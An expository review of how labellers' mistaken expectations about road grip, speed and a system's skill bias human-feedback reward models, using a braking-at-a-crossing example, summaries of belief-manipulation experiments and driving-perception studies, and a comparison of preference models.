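# Robustness of learned reward models when labeller expectations shift across conditions

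## Reward models, labellers and changing conditions

A reward model is a function, fitted to human feedback, that scores the behaviour of an AI system. Engineers use one when they cannot write the objective by hand. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving in a busy city, but most people can watch two stretches of driving and pick the better one. Engineers fit the reward model to many such judgements, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and have applied it to language models, robots and cars.

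Labellers, the people who give the feedback, often have to judge behaviour without seeing how it ends. A recording may stop while a car is still rolling towards a crossing, so the labeller judges the driving by whether they expect the car to stop in time. That expectation depends on their beliefs about the road and the car. If those beliefs are wrong, the label reflects both the mistake and what the labeller wants, and a reward model fitted to the label cannot directly separate the two. The mistake may do little harm on the roads where people gave labels, but on other roads the same reward model can give dangerous behaviour the higher score. A robust reward model would keep favouring the right behaviour when the road, the weather or the labellers' expectations change.

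### From a choice between clips to a way of driving

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definitions. A state is the situation at one moment: the car's speed, its distance from the crossing, the water on the road. An action is what the system does in that state. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, possibly with some randomness. Each action earns a reward $R(s,a)$, a single number, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, with later ones usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

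$$\text{return} = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Comparing single actions requires two more quantities. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy would choose in that state. Their difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Because this includes what happens after the action, the advantage of braking late depends on the grip of the road and on what the car does next, as well as on the reward.

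In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies $R$. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people supply it indirectly, through three processes that run at the same time. The current policy acts and produces recordings. A labeller watches two clips from those recordings and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network, the reward model, learns scores that fit all the choices so far, and the policy trains on those scores. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The contractors who labelled them had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip and a car in a video game to keep pace with the traffic.

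Fitting the network requires an assumption about how a labeller's choice relates to the rewards behind it, which is to say a preference model. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $R(A)$ for the summed reward of clip A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

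Only the difference counts. Two clips with equal sums give a coin toss, a lead of 1 gives the better clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting then means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. (Other preference models exist, and the choice among them matters for how a mistaken expectation gets into the reward.)

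Recent work still uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn rewards from pairwise comparisons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has labellers also tick the reasons for their choice, but fits the scores with the same formula. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to autonomous vehicles, with annotators choosing the more ethical of two trajectories. For language models, labellers compare two written answers to one prompt instead of two clips, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the canonical one.

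For the robotaxi company Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 segments of rare and difficult driving and had trained raters score three five-second candidate paths at a critical moment. Each path starts at 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more at their discretion. One team in the accompanying contest used this score directly as the reward for reinforcement learning, and its model, Poutine, outperformed the other methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail.

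The candidate paths in that dataset come from a motion-prediction model. Raters see each path plotted against the recorded movements of the other road users, in a tool that includes camera images and maps, but they do not see a car drive it. They have to judge for themselves whether a car could have stopped as plotted on a flooded or snowy surface, both of which appear in the dataset. A rater who overestimates the grip could deduct a point from an early stop for overly cautious braking and fail to deduct the two points that a late stop should lose.

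Labellers compare clips, but the training algorithm uses the fitted score to search for new behaviour, which may be quite unlike anything in the clips. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this gap alone can produce poor policies, even if the labellers were right about the road.

### A car approaching a crossing

In a simple example, a car nears a crossing and can brake late or early. Braking late earns a reward of 1 for saving time, braking early earns 0, and a skid subtracts 50. Only late braking can cause a skid, with a probability that depends on the road.

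| Road | Chance of a skid when braking late | Expected value of braking late | Expected value of braking early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5% | 1 − 0.005 × 50 = +0.75 | 0 |
| Wet | 10% | 1 − 0.10 × 50 = −4 | 0 |

So the car should brake late in the dry and early in the wet. The two choices are equally good when the skid probability is 2%, because 0.02 times 50 equals 1. Each outcome has the same value in both rows, and only the dynamics differ.

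The advantage of late braking changes sign between the dry and wet roads. For a policy that brakes late half the time, the average value and the advantage of late braking are both +0.375 on the dry road and both −2 on the wet road.

Suppose a labeller knows both skid probabilities, compares the expected values in the table, and chooses with the randomness that Bradley-Terry describes. That labeller picks late braking about 68% of the time in the dry and about 2% of the time in the wet. Learning the skid probability from the clips is harder. Nine in ten clips of late braking on the wet road show no skid, just a car that arrives a little sooner. A labeller who watches five of them has a 59% chance of never seeing a skid, so watching clips is a slow way to correct an optimistic belief.

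### What can differ between dry and wet

Suppose labellers choose late braking in dry clips and early braking in wet ones. The change could come from the road, from their beliefs about the road or the car, or from what they want. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, distinguish the true dynamics from the dynamics a person believes in, and both of these from the person's reward. Most methods implicitly assume that the true and believed dynamics are identical.

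When the true dynamics change, labels that reflect the change are correct. For example, late braking is worth less in the wet, so labellers are right to rate it lower there.

When conditions change, a labeller's beliefs about the dynamics may change too little or too much. Someone who has only driven in a dry climate might put the chance of skidding on a wet road at 0.5% and rate late braking there at +0.75. An anxious labeller might put the chance on a dry road at 5% and reject late braking that was sensible. Shaheen and colleagues give the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, which may lead a system that learns from them to infer that they like long routes.

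Beliefs about the system's skill are a separate matter, because a person can know the road exactly and still misjudge the driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that can reach its destination by a short path along a cliff edge or a long path well away from it. The cliff path is better for a car that will repeat it precisely and drive well afterwards. For a car that will wobble, a label in its favour can end in a fall. The crossing has its own version: the labeller approves of late braking on the assumption that the car will hit the brakes at exactly the right point, and in service the car is sometimes a beat later still. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the relevant skill is the skill the system will have after training. That makes this belief awkward to check, since the trained system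 does not exist yet when the labeller answers. (Experiments with human participants, described in the next section, found that both kinds of belief alter the feedback people give.)

What the labeller wants can also depend on the condition. A passenger may simply prefer a gentler ride in the rain. If the unpleasantness of hard, late braking in the rain lowers its value to that passenger by 2, late braking is worth 1 − 2 = −1, even on a wet road where skids are impossible. A reward model that learns this has learned a real preference and needs no correction. Forcing the same reward on every road would discard that preference.

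There is some evidence that passengers do feel this way, but it is ambiguous. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a high-fidelity simulator to drive people along rural roads in four styles, one of which imitated their own, under two weather conditions. The 32 who finished tended to prefer a more passive style, and the discussion suggests that failing to adapt the style to bad weather may reduce comfort and felt safety. But felt safety depends partly on whether passengers believe the car will skid, so a low rating for a brisk ride in simulated rain might reflect taste, an estimate of the risk, or doubt about the car, and a comfort questionnaire does not distinguish between them.

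The same difficulty affects labels generally. A labeller might choose early braking in the rain because they know the true figure is 10%, believe it is 40%, distrust the car, or enjoy a soft stop. Even the direction of a change can mislead. Haselberger and colleagues cite studies in which drivers left longer gaps in fog, and another in which some drivers followed the car ahead more closely because they were afraid of losing it as a reference point, though both groups presumably wanted to arrive safely.

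Of the four things that can differ, only a false belief is an error, so a correction has to target that belief without changing the preference.

### Systematic error and random noise

People also mislabel by accident, for example because they blink or press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

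On the wet road, a well-informed labeller who would otherwise choose late braking 1.8% of the time chooses it about 6.6% of the time if 10% of answers are slips decided by coin toss. With enough labels, a fitting procedure that includes this slip rate recovers the true difference of −4. If the procedure leaves the slips out, the estimate settles near −2.6. That is too small in magnitude but has the right sign, because coin-toss answers pull the estimate towards zero but cannot change its sign.

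Now take labellers who know nothing about wet roads and assume the dry figure of 0.5%. They choose late braking 68% of the time, just as they would in the dry. With 100 labels the observed share is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 by about half a point. The estimate becomes very precise, and what it converges on is +0.75, when the truth is −4. More labels average out independent slips because the slips fall on both sides. A shared false belief pushes every answer the same way, so there is nothing to cancel it. (If each labeller had a private misconception, some of the errors would offset one another, though not exactly. People who learned to drive in the same climate are unlikely to be so obliging.)

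The statistical theory has the same limits. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the standard fitting method converges on the true reward when that reward is a linear function and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Labellers who misjudge the probability of a skid violate the second condition, at least if the reward is meant to describe the real road.

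Many preference models include a noise parameter $\alpha$ for how reliably people choose, so that the chance of preferring A depends on $\alpha(R(A) - R(B))$. A higher $\alpha$ describes a more consistent labeller. A positive $\alpha$ changes the size of the reward difference but not its sign, so it cannot account for a labeller who reliably prefers the worse option because they are mistaken about where it leads.

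*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) criticises an older family of methods, which infer preferences from what people do, for assuming that people are fully informed. In one example, a walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café on a day when the noodle shop is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. An algorithm that assumes full knowledge rules out this explanation and must attribute the detour to something else, such as carelessness.

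Random noise can still do harm in practice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which adding noise to stated preferences made the trained policy much worse, even though the reward model still predicted held-out choices well. The noisy model matched the true reward on familiar behaviour but failed once training pushed the policy beyond it. Averaging out the noise requires enough labels in the situations the policy will reach.

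Not every false belief does serious harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour led to only small errors in the inferred reward, both in simulations and with real human demonstrations. At the crossing, a labeller's choice depends on whether they put the skid probability above or below the 2% break-even point. A labeller who puts the wet skid probability at 3% instead of 10% is badly wrong and values late braking at −0.5, but still prefers to brake early, which is correct. A much smaller error, putting the dry probability at 3% instead of 0.5%, leads a labeller to prefer early braking when late braking is better.

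## Evidence that expectations change the feedback people give

The calculations for the crossing assume that labellers use their beliefs about the road when they choose between two clips. If a labeller instead favours driving that looks smooth, or judges only what happens before the clip ends, a false belief about wet roads would not affect the label. To test the assumption, researchers have to change what people expect while keeping the goal and the behaviour shown the same, then check whether the feedback changes. They have done this with planned paths across a map, with simulated driving and, less cleanly, with a robot that carries coffee.

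### Paths across grass and ice

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct of these tests, a randomised trial with 211 people, and presented it at IJCAI-ECAI in August 2026. Each participant helped a cartoon elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with between 12 and 25 holes in it. On stable ground, Elfie can safely walk right beside a hole, so a short path is best. On slippery ground, each tile beside a hole carries a one-in-three chance of sliding in. To work out the best routes, the researchers scored a fall at −100, each step at −1 and the cookie at +10. One slippery tile beside a hole lowers the score by about 33 points on average, far more than a detour of several steps does. Choosing between late and early braking involves the same trade-off.

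The researchers shaped participants' beliefs in two stages. They first showed everyone two landscapes, one of dry yellow grass and one of ice and snow, and randomly assigned each person to work with one of them. To record their initial beliefs and behaviour, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge of the holes and drew a path of their own. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a message saying either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the drop. Everyone again rated the risk of slipping, then gave feedback on Elfie's plans.

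Participants gave feedback in three games. In the comparison game, they chose the better of two paths, one planned for stable ground and one for slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a proposed path to improve it. In the third game, modelled on an off switch, they could place up to five obstacles, each of which cut Elfie's plan short and made her replan from there. The researchers measured how closely each resulting path matched the best path for slippery ground and the best path for stable ground, then combined the two measurements into one score, in units of one standard deviation across all participants. A higher score means more cautious feedback.

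Participants never saw Elfie walk. Seeing whether she slipped would have taught them about the ground and changed their beliefs during the experiment.

Because the messages were assigned at random, a reliable difference in feedback between the two groups must come from the message. Showing that the message worked by changing beliefs requires a further step, called mediation analysis. Let $a$ be the effect of the message on the rated risk of slipping, and let $b$ be how much the feedback changes with rated risk among people who read the same message. The product $a \times b$ is the indirect effect, the part that passes through belief. The direct effect is any effect the message still has at a fixed rated risk.

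| Effect of reading "stable" instead of "slippery" | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| On rated risk of slipping ($a$) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution per unit of rated risk ($b$) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect on caution ($a \times b$) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect on caution | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On grass, people who read that the ground was stable rated the risk about 1.3 standard deviations lower than people who read that it was slippery. Each one-standard-deviation increase in rated risk was associated with feedback that was about 0.45 standard deviations more cautious. Multiplying these two estimates, $a$ and $b$, gives the indirect effect. Shaheen and colleagues calculated an interval for this effect in each landscape by drawing 20,000 plausible values of $a$ and $b$. Neither interval includes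 zero, so in both landscapes what people read appears to affect their feedback at least partly by changing their beliefs about risk.

The direct and indirect effects add up to about −1.07 on grass and −0.99 on ice, so the message shifted the feedback by roughly one standard deviation in each landscape. Rated risk accounts for just over half of that shift on grass but only a third on ice. The rest could still reflect belief, since one answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what somebody thinks about ice. It could also reflect obedience, if participants took the message as a hint about which paths the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground and never telling people which path to choose, but the message opened with "BE CAREFUL!" in capitals, which is close to an instruction.

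The evidence that beliefs change feedback is also weaker than the evidence that messages change beliefs, because the researchers could randomly assign only the messages. General nervousness, for example, may make a person both rate edges as risky and like long detours. The analysis adjusts for each person's starting answers, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this problem.

The effect did not differ significantly between the three games, so developers cannot expect to avoid the influence of false beliefs by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. The trial is weaker evidence that the effects are equal in size, because with about a hundred people per landscape a moderate difference would be easy to miss. The indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass than on ice, but the interval runs from 0.102 smaller to 0.641 larger, so belief may matter equally in both landscapes or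 a good deal more on grass.

A grid of tiles is very different from a road, and Shaheen and colleagues point out that their two messages were drastic opposites, whereas real misconceptions tend to be subtler. Most participants were students, with an average age of 20, and 98% of the sample were in Arizona at the time, so probably few of them had much practice on ice.

In most real labelling, people also watch the system act, which might correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching is enough. A cautious person may stop the system before it tries the action that would prove safe. In the off-switch game, for example, a participant who blocks every path along an edge would never find out whether the edge was slippery. People also often hold on to their beliefs about risk when the evidence goes against them.

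The trial shows that feedback depends on what people believe. But because the maps had no true level of grip, it cannot show how often labellers hold false beliefs or how far off those beliefs are.

### Trust in a simulated car

Dandekar and colleagues varied what people believed about the driver while keeping the road the same. They recorded clips in CARLA, a driving simulator, and randomly divided participants into three groups. One group began with a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower vehicle. A second group watched the car start from the same place, drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw neither video.

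Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One showed faster driving that would go badly if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error. In one pair, the car waits behind a slow driver in one clip, and overtakes and returns safely to its lane in the other. Nothing goes wrong in either clip, so the choice depends partly on whether the viewer trusts the car to overtake safely again. The instructions encouraged this thinking by telling people that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

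People who had watched the crashes gave more cautious answers than people who had watched the competent driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015 after a correction for comparing three groups), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues describe as a small effect. If you pick one person at random from each of the two groups and compare their average answers, the person who saw the crashes is more cautious about 66% of the time, assuming no ties. An ineffective video would give 50%.

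Neither video group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the competent one). With only 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect, so these results do not rule out an effect of either video on its own. The lower p-value for the crash video hints that it had the larger effect, perhaps because people assume that a car on a road is competent until they see otherwise, but the study was too small to establish this.

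Dandekar and colleagues excluded 113 of their 259 participants (44%) for failing at least one of two attention checks, leaving 146. In one check a car hit a guardrail, and in the other a car ran a red light. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer the good driving and report extreme confidence in that answer, so the checks would have excluded somebody who clearly preferred the good driving but was slightly less sure. The researchers then dropped eight more people at random to make the groups equal. The remaining sample consists of attentive people who are comfortable with strong opinions, and a labelling company's workforce may be more varied.

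The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues explain that low confidence on online survey platforms often means that a participant is rushing or has lost interest. Excluding less confident answers is a sensible precaution, but a video can change people's confidence as well as their preferences.

Suppose the videos had no effect on preferences, and people in both groups favoured the cautious clip in 9 of the 15 pairs. After the crash video, people might feel extremely confident about 6 of their 9 cautious choices and only 2 of their 6 fast ones, so 75% of the answers that pass the confidence filter would be cautious. After the competent video, people might feel extremely confident about 4 choices of each kind, which would give 50%. The filter would then have created a large difference between two groups with identical preferences. Dandekar and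 colleagues call their analysis conservative, which fairly describes their correction for multiple comparisons, but the confidence filter could push the result in either direction.

It is also unclear exactly what the videos changed. After watching, people in the two video groups wrote which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 used each reply to rate the car's safety from 1 to 10. The ratings were lower after the crash video. Dandekar and colleagues take this as evidence that the video changed beliefs about the car, but people who have just watched a crash will naturally mention crashes when asked what the car should learn. The crash video may also have made people warier of traffic in general or temporarily more concerned about safety. The study by Shaheen and colleagues has an advantage here because its participants rated the specific risk that the message was about.

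Even so, a single short video changed how people judged identical clips of legal driving. A company could accidentally influence its labellers in the same way, for instance by opening the instructions with a video of its car's best moments.

### A robot with an umbrella

Labellers may form expectations from a machine's appearance alone. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, asked people to rate a robot that buys coffee at a café and delivers it to an office. If it rains, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a mobile robot that did not look human. Both robots gave the same seven demonstrations, which included sunny and rainy days, trips with and without the umbrella, and trips on which the coffee spilled.

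Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the chance of a spill when the robot used an umbrella at 2.92 on average for the mobile robot and 3.58 for the humanoid. They rated how much they cared about the robot getting wet at 2.83 for the mobile robot and 3.67 for the humanoid. Participants thus expected the humanoid to be more likely to spill and cared more about keeping it dry. In the simulation, however, Gong and Zhang had made the humanoid less likely to spill, which participants had no way of knowing.

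Participants also rated the two robots differently. They gave the humanoid low marks when it went out in the rain without an umbrella and when it took one on a sunny day. They gave low marks to fewer of the mobile robot's demonstrations. The false belief about spilling could have affected the ratings, but so could the stated preference, which also changed with the robot's appearance.

The stated preference may itself depend on a belief. People might mind a humanoid getting wet because they feel some sympathy for it or because they think rain will damage it. A reward model should learn to keep the robot dry if the reason is sympathy, but if the reason is damage, that depends on whether the robot is waterproof. The question about caring does not distinguish between these reasons.

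The study was also very small. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people for each robot through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and discarded those who failed a sanity check or finished in under three minutes. That left 12 for each robot. The difference in the answers about spilling (p = 0.047) comes to a total of eight scale points across twelve people, so a few different answers could have erased it. The study is better as an illustration of how the problem arises than as a measurement of its size. (Gong and Zhang's main purpose was to test an algorithm that estimates beliefs and preferences together.)

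### How fast a car seems to be going

In the first two experiments, the researchers planted the expectation themselves. On real roads, people form false expectations on their own, and decades of driving research give some idea of which ones. Most of this research concerns drivers, though. A driver who misjudges speed presses the pedal too hard or too lightly, whereas a labeller who misjudges it gives the wrong clip the higher mark, and that mistake may then influence a whole fleet. Drivers also feel the car accelerate, hear the engine and see the road on both sides, while a labeller may have only a small picture on a screen. An error found in drivers is therefore a reason to test labellers for it, but labellers may not share it, or may err in the opposite direction.

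Fog is a good example because the research on drivers changed direction. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, suggested that drivers in fog speed up because they believe they are going more slowly than they are. This became a popular explanation for accidents in fog. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, noticed that earlier experiments had imitated fog by fading the whole scene equally, which is closer to what a driver sees through a dirty or misted windscreen. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones.

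Pretto and colleagues tested both versions in a virtual-reality driving simulator, with the same overall loss of contrast in each. In one experiment, twelve experienced drivers watched pairs of moving scenes and judged which was faster. In another, ten different drivers tried to hold a target speed without a speedometer. Both experiments used speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h, and the table gives averages over the three.

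| Visibility | Speed that seemed equal to the clear scene | Speed people drove when aiming for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate even fade | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe even fade | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In severe fog, a scene moving at 42 km/h looked as fast as a clear scene at 65, so people overestimated their speed and drove more slowly. With an even fade, a scene had to move at about 95 km/h to look as fast as the clear one, so people underestimated their speed and drove faster. (The drivers exceeded the targets even in clear conditions, so the meaningful comparison is with the first row.)

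Pretto and colleagues attribute the difference to where in the driver's view fog reduces contrast. Fog hides the distant road in the centre, but the nearby road at the edges stays visible and seems to rush past. To test this, they created an "anti-fog" that hid nearby objects and left distant ones clear. People then underestimated speed instead of overestimating it, and a scene moving at about 122 km/h looked as fast as a clear scene moving at 60 km/h.

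*The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (2021) reviews earlier work and reports that later research mostly supports this account. It adds a second error that may be more dangerous: people overestimate distances in fog, so they may follow the car ahead too closely. Results for reduced contrast in general are less consistent. *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* (2021) describes an experiment with a video-based simulator in which lower contrast made speeds seem slower and harder to tell apart. It also describes a more sophisticated experiment in which lower contrast made people judge speed less accurately but did not make speeds harder to tell apart.

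The way a clip shows bad weather could therefore affect labels as much as the weather itself. If a simulator draws fog properly, with distant objects fading first, labellers might overestimate the car's speed and mark down a sensible approach to the crossing. If the camera lens is misted, or the simulator lays a grey film over the whole picture, they might underestimate the speed and approve of an approach that is too fast. These are only guesses. Pretto and colleagues used a simulator with a panoramic screen that filled the driver's entire field of view, according to the commentary *Motion Perception*, and their explanation depends on what people see at the edges of their vision. A clip in a browser window covers hardly any of that area.

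*Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* (2023) comes closer to what labellers do, comparing people's continuous ratings of speed with the actual speed across a set of driving videos. People underestimated speed most on straight roads, for instance while the car was speeding up or the gap to the vehicle ahead was growing. They overestimated it most at moments such as curves, or when the car was slowing down. A car that brakes late travels fast for longer on the straight before the crossing, while one that brakes early spends more of the clip slowing down. If labellers make the same errors, they could see less difference in speed between the two than there is, which would favour late braking.

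Experience may also affect feedback. In *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective*, people overestimated low speeds and underestimated high ones, and were most accurate between 25 and 35 mph. Participants with driving experience underestimated only the highest speeds, while those without it underestimated by more and more as speed rose. A company that hires labellers without asking whether they drive may therefore collect more lenient labels on fast roads than on slow ones.

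Labellers who see the car from outside, for example in roadside camera footage, have a different task again. *The effect of contrast on perceived speed in a road-crossing scenario* (Sudkamp, Korec and Souto, 2023) notes that road research on contrast has concentrated on how drivers perceive their own speed. A vehicle's appearance also seems to affect how onlookers judge its speed. In *Putting Up a Big Front* (2016), people estimated the speed of approaching cars at 46.9 km/h on average when the front of the car was small and 43.5 km/h when it was large. Cars that looked less powerful also seemed 1 km/h faster. These errors are modest, but they would affect every clip of a given vehicle in the same way, so more labels would not average them out.

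### Grip and stopping distance

Even a labeller who judges the speed correctly still has to work out whether the car can stop. People find this hard because stopping distance rises faster than speed. On a level road,

$$\text{stopping distance} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the driver's reaction time, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. On good dry asphalt $\mu$ is about 0.8. With a reaction time of one second, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 26 metres, and a car at 60 km/h needs about 34. At the point where the first car has stopped, the second is still moving at about 41 km/h. Few people would guess a figure that high from a difference of only 10 km/h at the start.

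Earlier European experiments found that people overestimate how quickly they could slow down when driving above the speed limit, compared with driving within it. Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues (2012) reproduced this result with participants in the United States in *Effects of main actor, outcome and affect on biased braking speed judgments*. The participants judged a driving scenario instead of driving, which makes the task more like labelling than most research on drivers. It still differs from comparing two clips, because a labeller does not have to estimate the remaining speed as a number. But the same error would make a fast approach to the crossing with late braking look safer than it is.

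Stopping distance is harder to calculate on a wet road. The Australian motoring club RAA calculates in *The common driving mistake putting you at risk this winter* that a wet road lengthens the stopping distance by 37% at 80 km/h and 44% at 110 km/h. Since the percentage grows with speed, a labeller who makes the same allowance for rain on every road will allow too little on a fast one. In another RAA example, two cars brake from 50 km/h, and when the car on the dry road has stopped, the one on the wet road is still travelling at 33 km/h.

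Wet roads also differ in grip. *Estimation of Water Depth on Road Surfaces Using Accelerometric Signals* (2022) attributes the higher risk of accidents on wet roads to both lower friction and drivers' perception. Friction falls steeply as the water gets deeper, and the tests the paper cites covered depths from about 0.1 to 5 millimetres. A labeller can probably see from a clip that a road is wet, but would struggle to tell one millimetre of water from three.

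People tend to judge a road's grip by how it looks, and they are not good at it. Drivers in simulators slow down in wintry conditions but adjust their speed little between different levels of winter grip. They also slow down more on a slippery stretch that looks icy than on stretches that look dry, unless a warning tells them the surface is slippery. The effect of the warning fits the experiment with Elfie, in which a written message changed people's judgements of risk even when it contradicted the picture. A labeller who sees no ice and reads no warning has little reason to expect a skid.

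How well people brake on a wet road is separate from how well they judge braking, but it could still influence what labellers expect. Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* reports on 172 emergency stops in Danish braking trials. Most of the ordinary drivers needed up to 20% more distance than professional test drivers, and the gap was widest on wet roads. Ordinary drivers also improved with repetition. If labellers imagine the car braking as they would, they may expect too long a stop from a car that brakes like a professional. This error would make them too cautious, while the error that Svenson and colleagues studied would make them too lenient. The research on drivers cannot show which error is stronger in a person watching a clip.

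### Weather in ratings of real driving

These errors are hard to identify in ratings of real driving because the effect of weather is hard to isolate. Each scene in Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset comes from a real recording, so it has only one kind of weather. If raters are harsher on late braking in flooded scenes than in dry ones, they may be responding to the water, or to differences in the junctions, traffic and candidate paths.

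A simulator can keep the driving the same and change only the weather. Haselberger and colleagues came close to this with simulated rides in two kinds of weather, but their comfort ratings cannot separate taste from fear of a skid. Dandekar and colleagues used paired driving clips, the kind of data a reward model learns from, but they changed beliefs about the car's skill rather than the weather. Shaheen and colleagues varied the look of the ground and the stated grip independently, which is the right design for separating taste from fear of slipping, but their task involved an elf on a grid rather than a car.

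The same design would work at the crossing. Labellers would compare late and early braking in clips that show identical driving on a road that looks dry or wet. A message assigned at random would describe the grip as good or poor, and each labeller would estimate the chance of a skid before choosing. On the wet road, where the true chance is 10%, a labeller who estimates 0.5% and prefers late braking probably has a false belief about the road. One who estimates 10% and prefers early braking is well informed. A labeller who estimates 0.5% and still prefers early braking may like gentle driving in the rain or doubt that the car will brake on time. A second question about the car's skill would help to distinguish these reasons.

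## How a mistaken expectation enters the learned reward

A labeller's expectations affect the labels but are never recorded. The algorithm that fits the reward, called the learner below, uses a preference model to account for each label. If that model leaves out what the labeller expected, a false belief about the road ends up in the reward. Researchers have proposed several preference models that treat expectations differently, so whether a given false belief ruins the reward can depend on which model the learner uses.

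### Four ways to score a clip

Four of these models use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in the score they give each clip. (The noise parameter $\alpha$ is 1 in the examples that follow.) For a clip that passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$ with actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, and leaving out discounting, the scores are:

| Preference model | Score of a clip | What the model assumes about expectations |
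|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)$ | They play no part |
| Regret-based | $\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$ | The labeller knows the true dynamics and expects the best possible behaviour |
| Belief-based | $\sum_t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$ | The labeller expects the behaviour of an imagined policy |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | The labeller has some estimate of what follows, right or wrong |

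Christiano and colleagues modelled labellers as judging a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Such a labeller would judge an overtaking manoeuvre only by the seconds recorded, even if the clip stopped with a lorry coming the other way. Their results suggest that people look further ahead. On some tasks, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward, possibly because labellers gave credit for progress before any reward arrived. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites those experiments as evidence that labellers anticipate future rewards.

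The regret-based preference model proposed by Knox and colleagues scores each action by $A^*$, its advantage under the optimal policy. The best action in a state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a clip's total score measures how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. This model can explain why a labeller dislikes a risky action that happened to turn out well. But it assumes the labeller knows the true dynamics and the optimal policy, and engineers often build AI systems for tasks where people know neither.

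Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the labeller expects the system to follow after training. Their formula still calculates the advantages from the true dynamics, so taken literally it allows the labeller to be wrong about the policy but assumes they know the dynamics.

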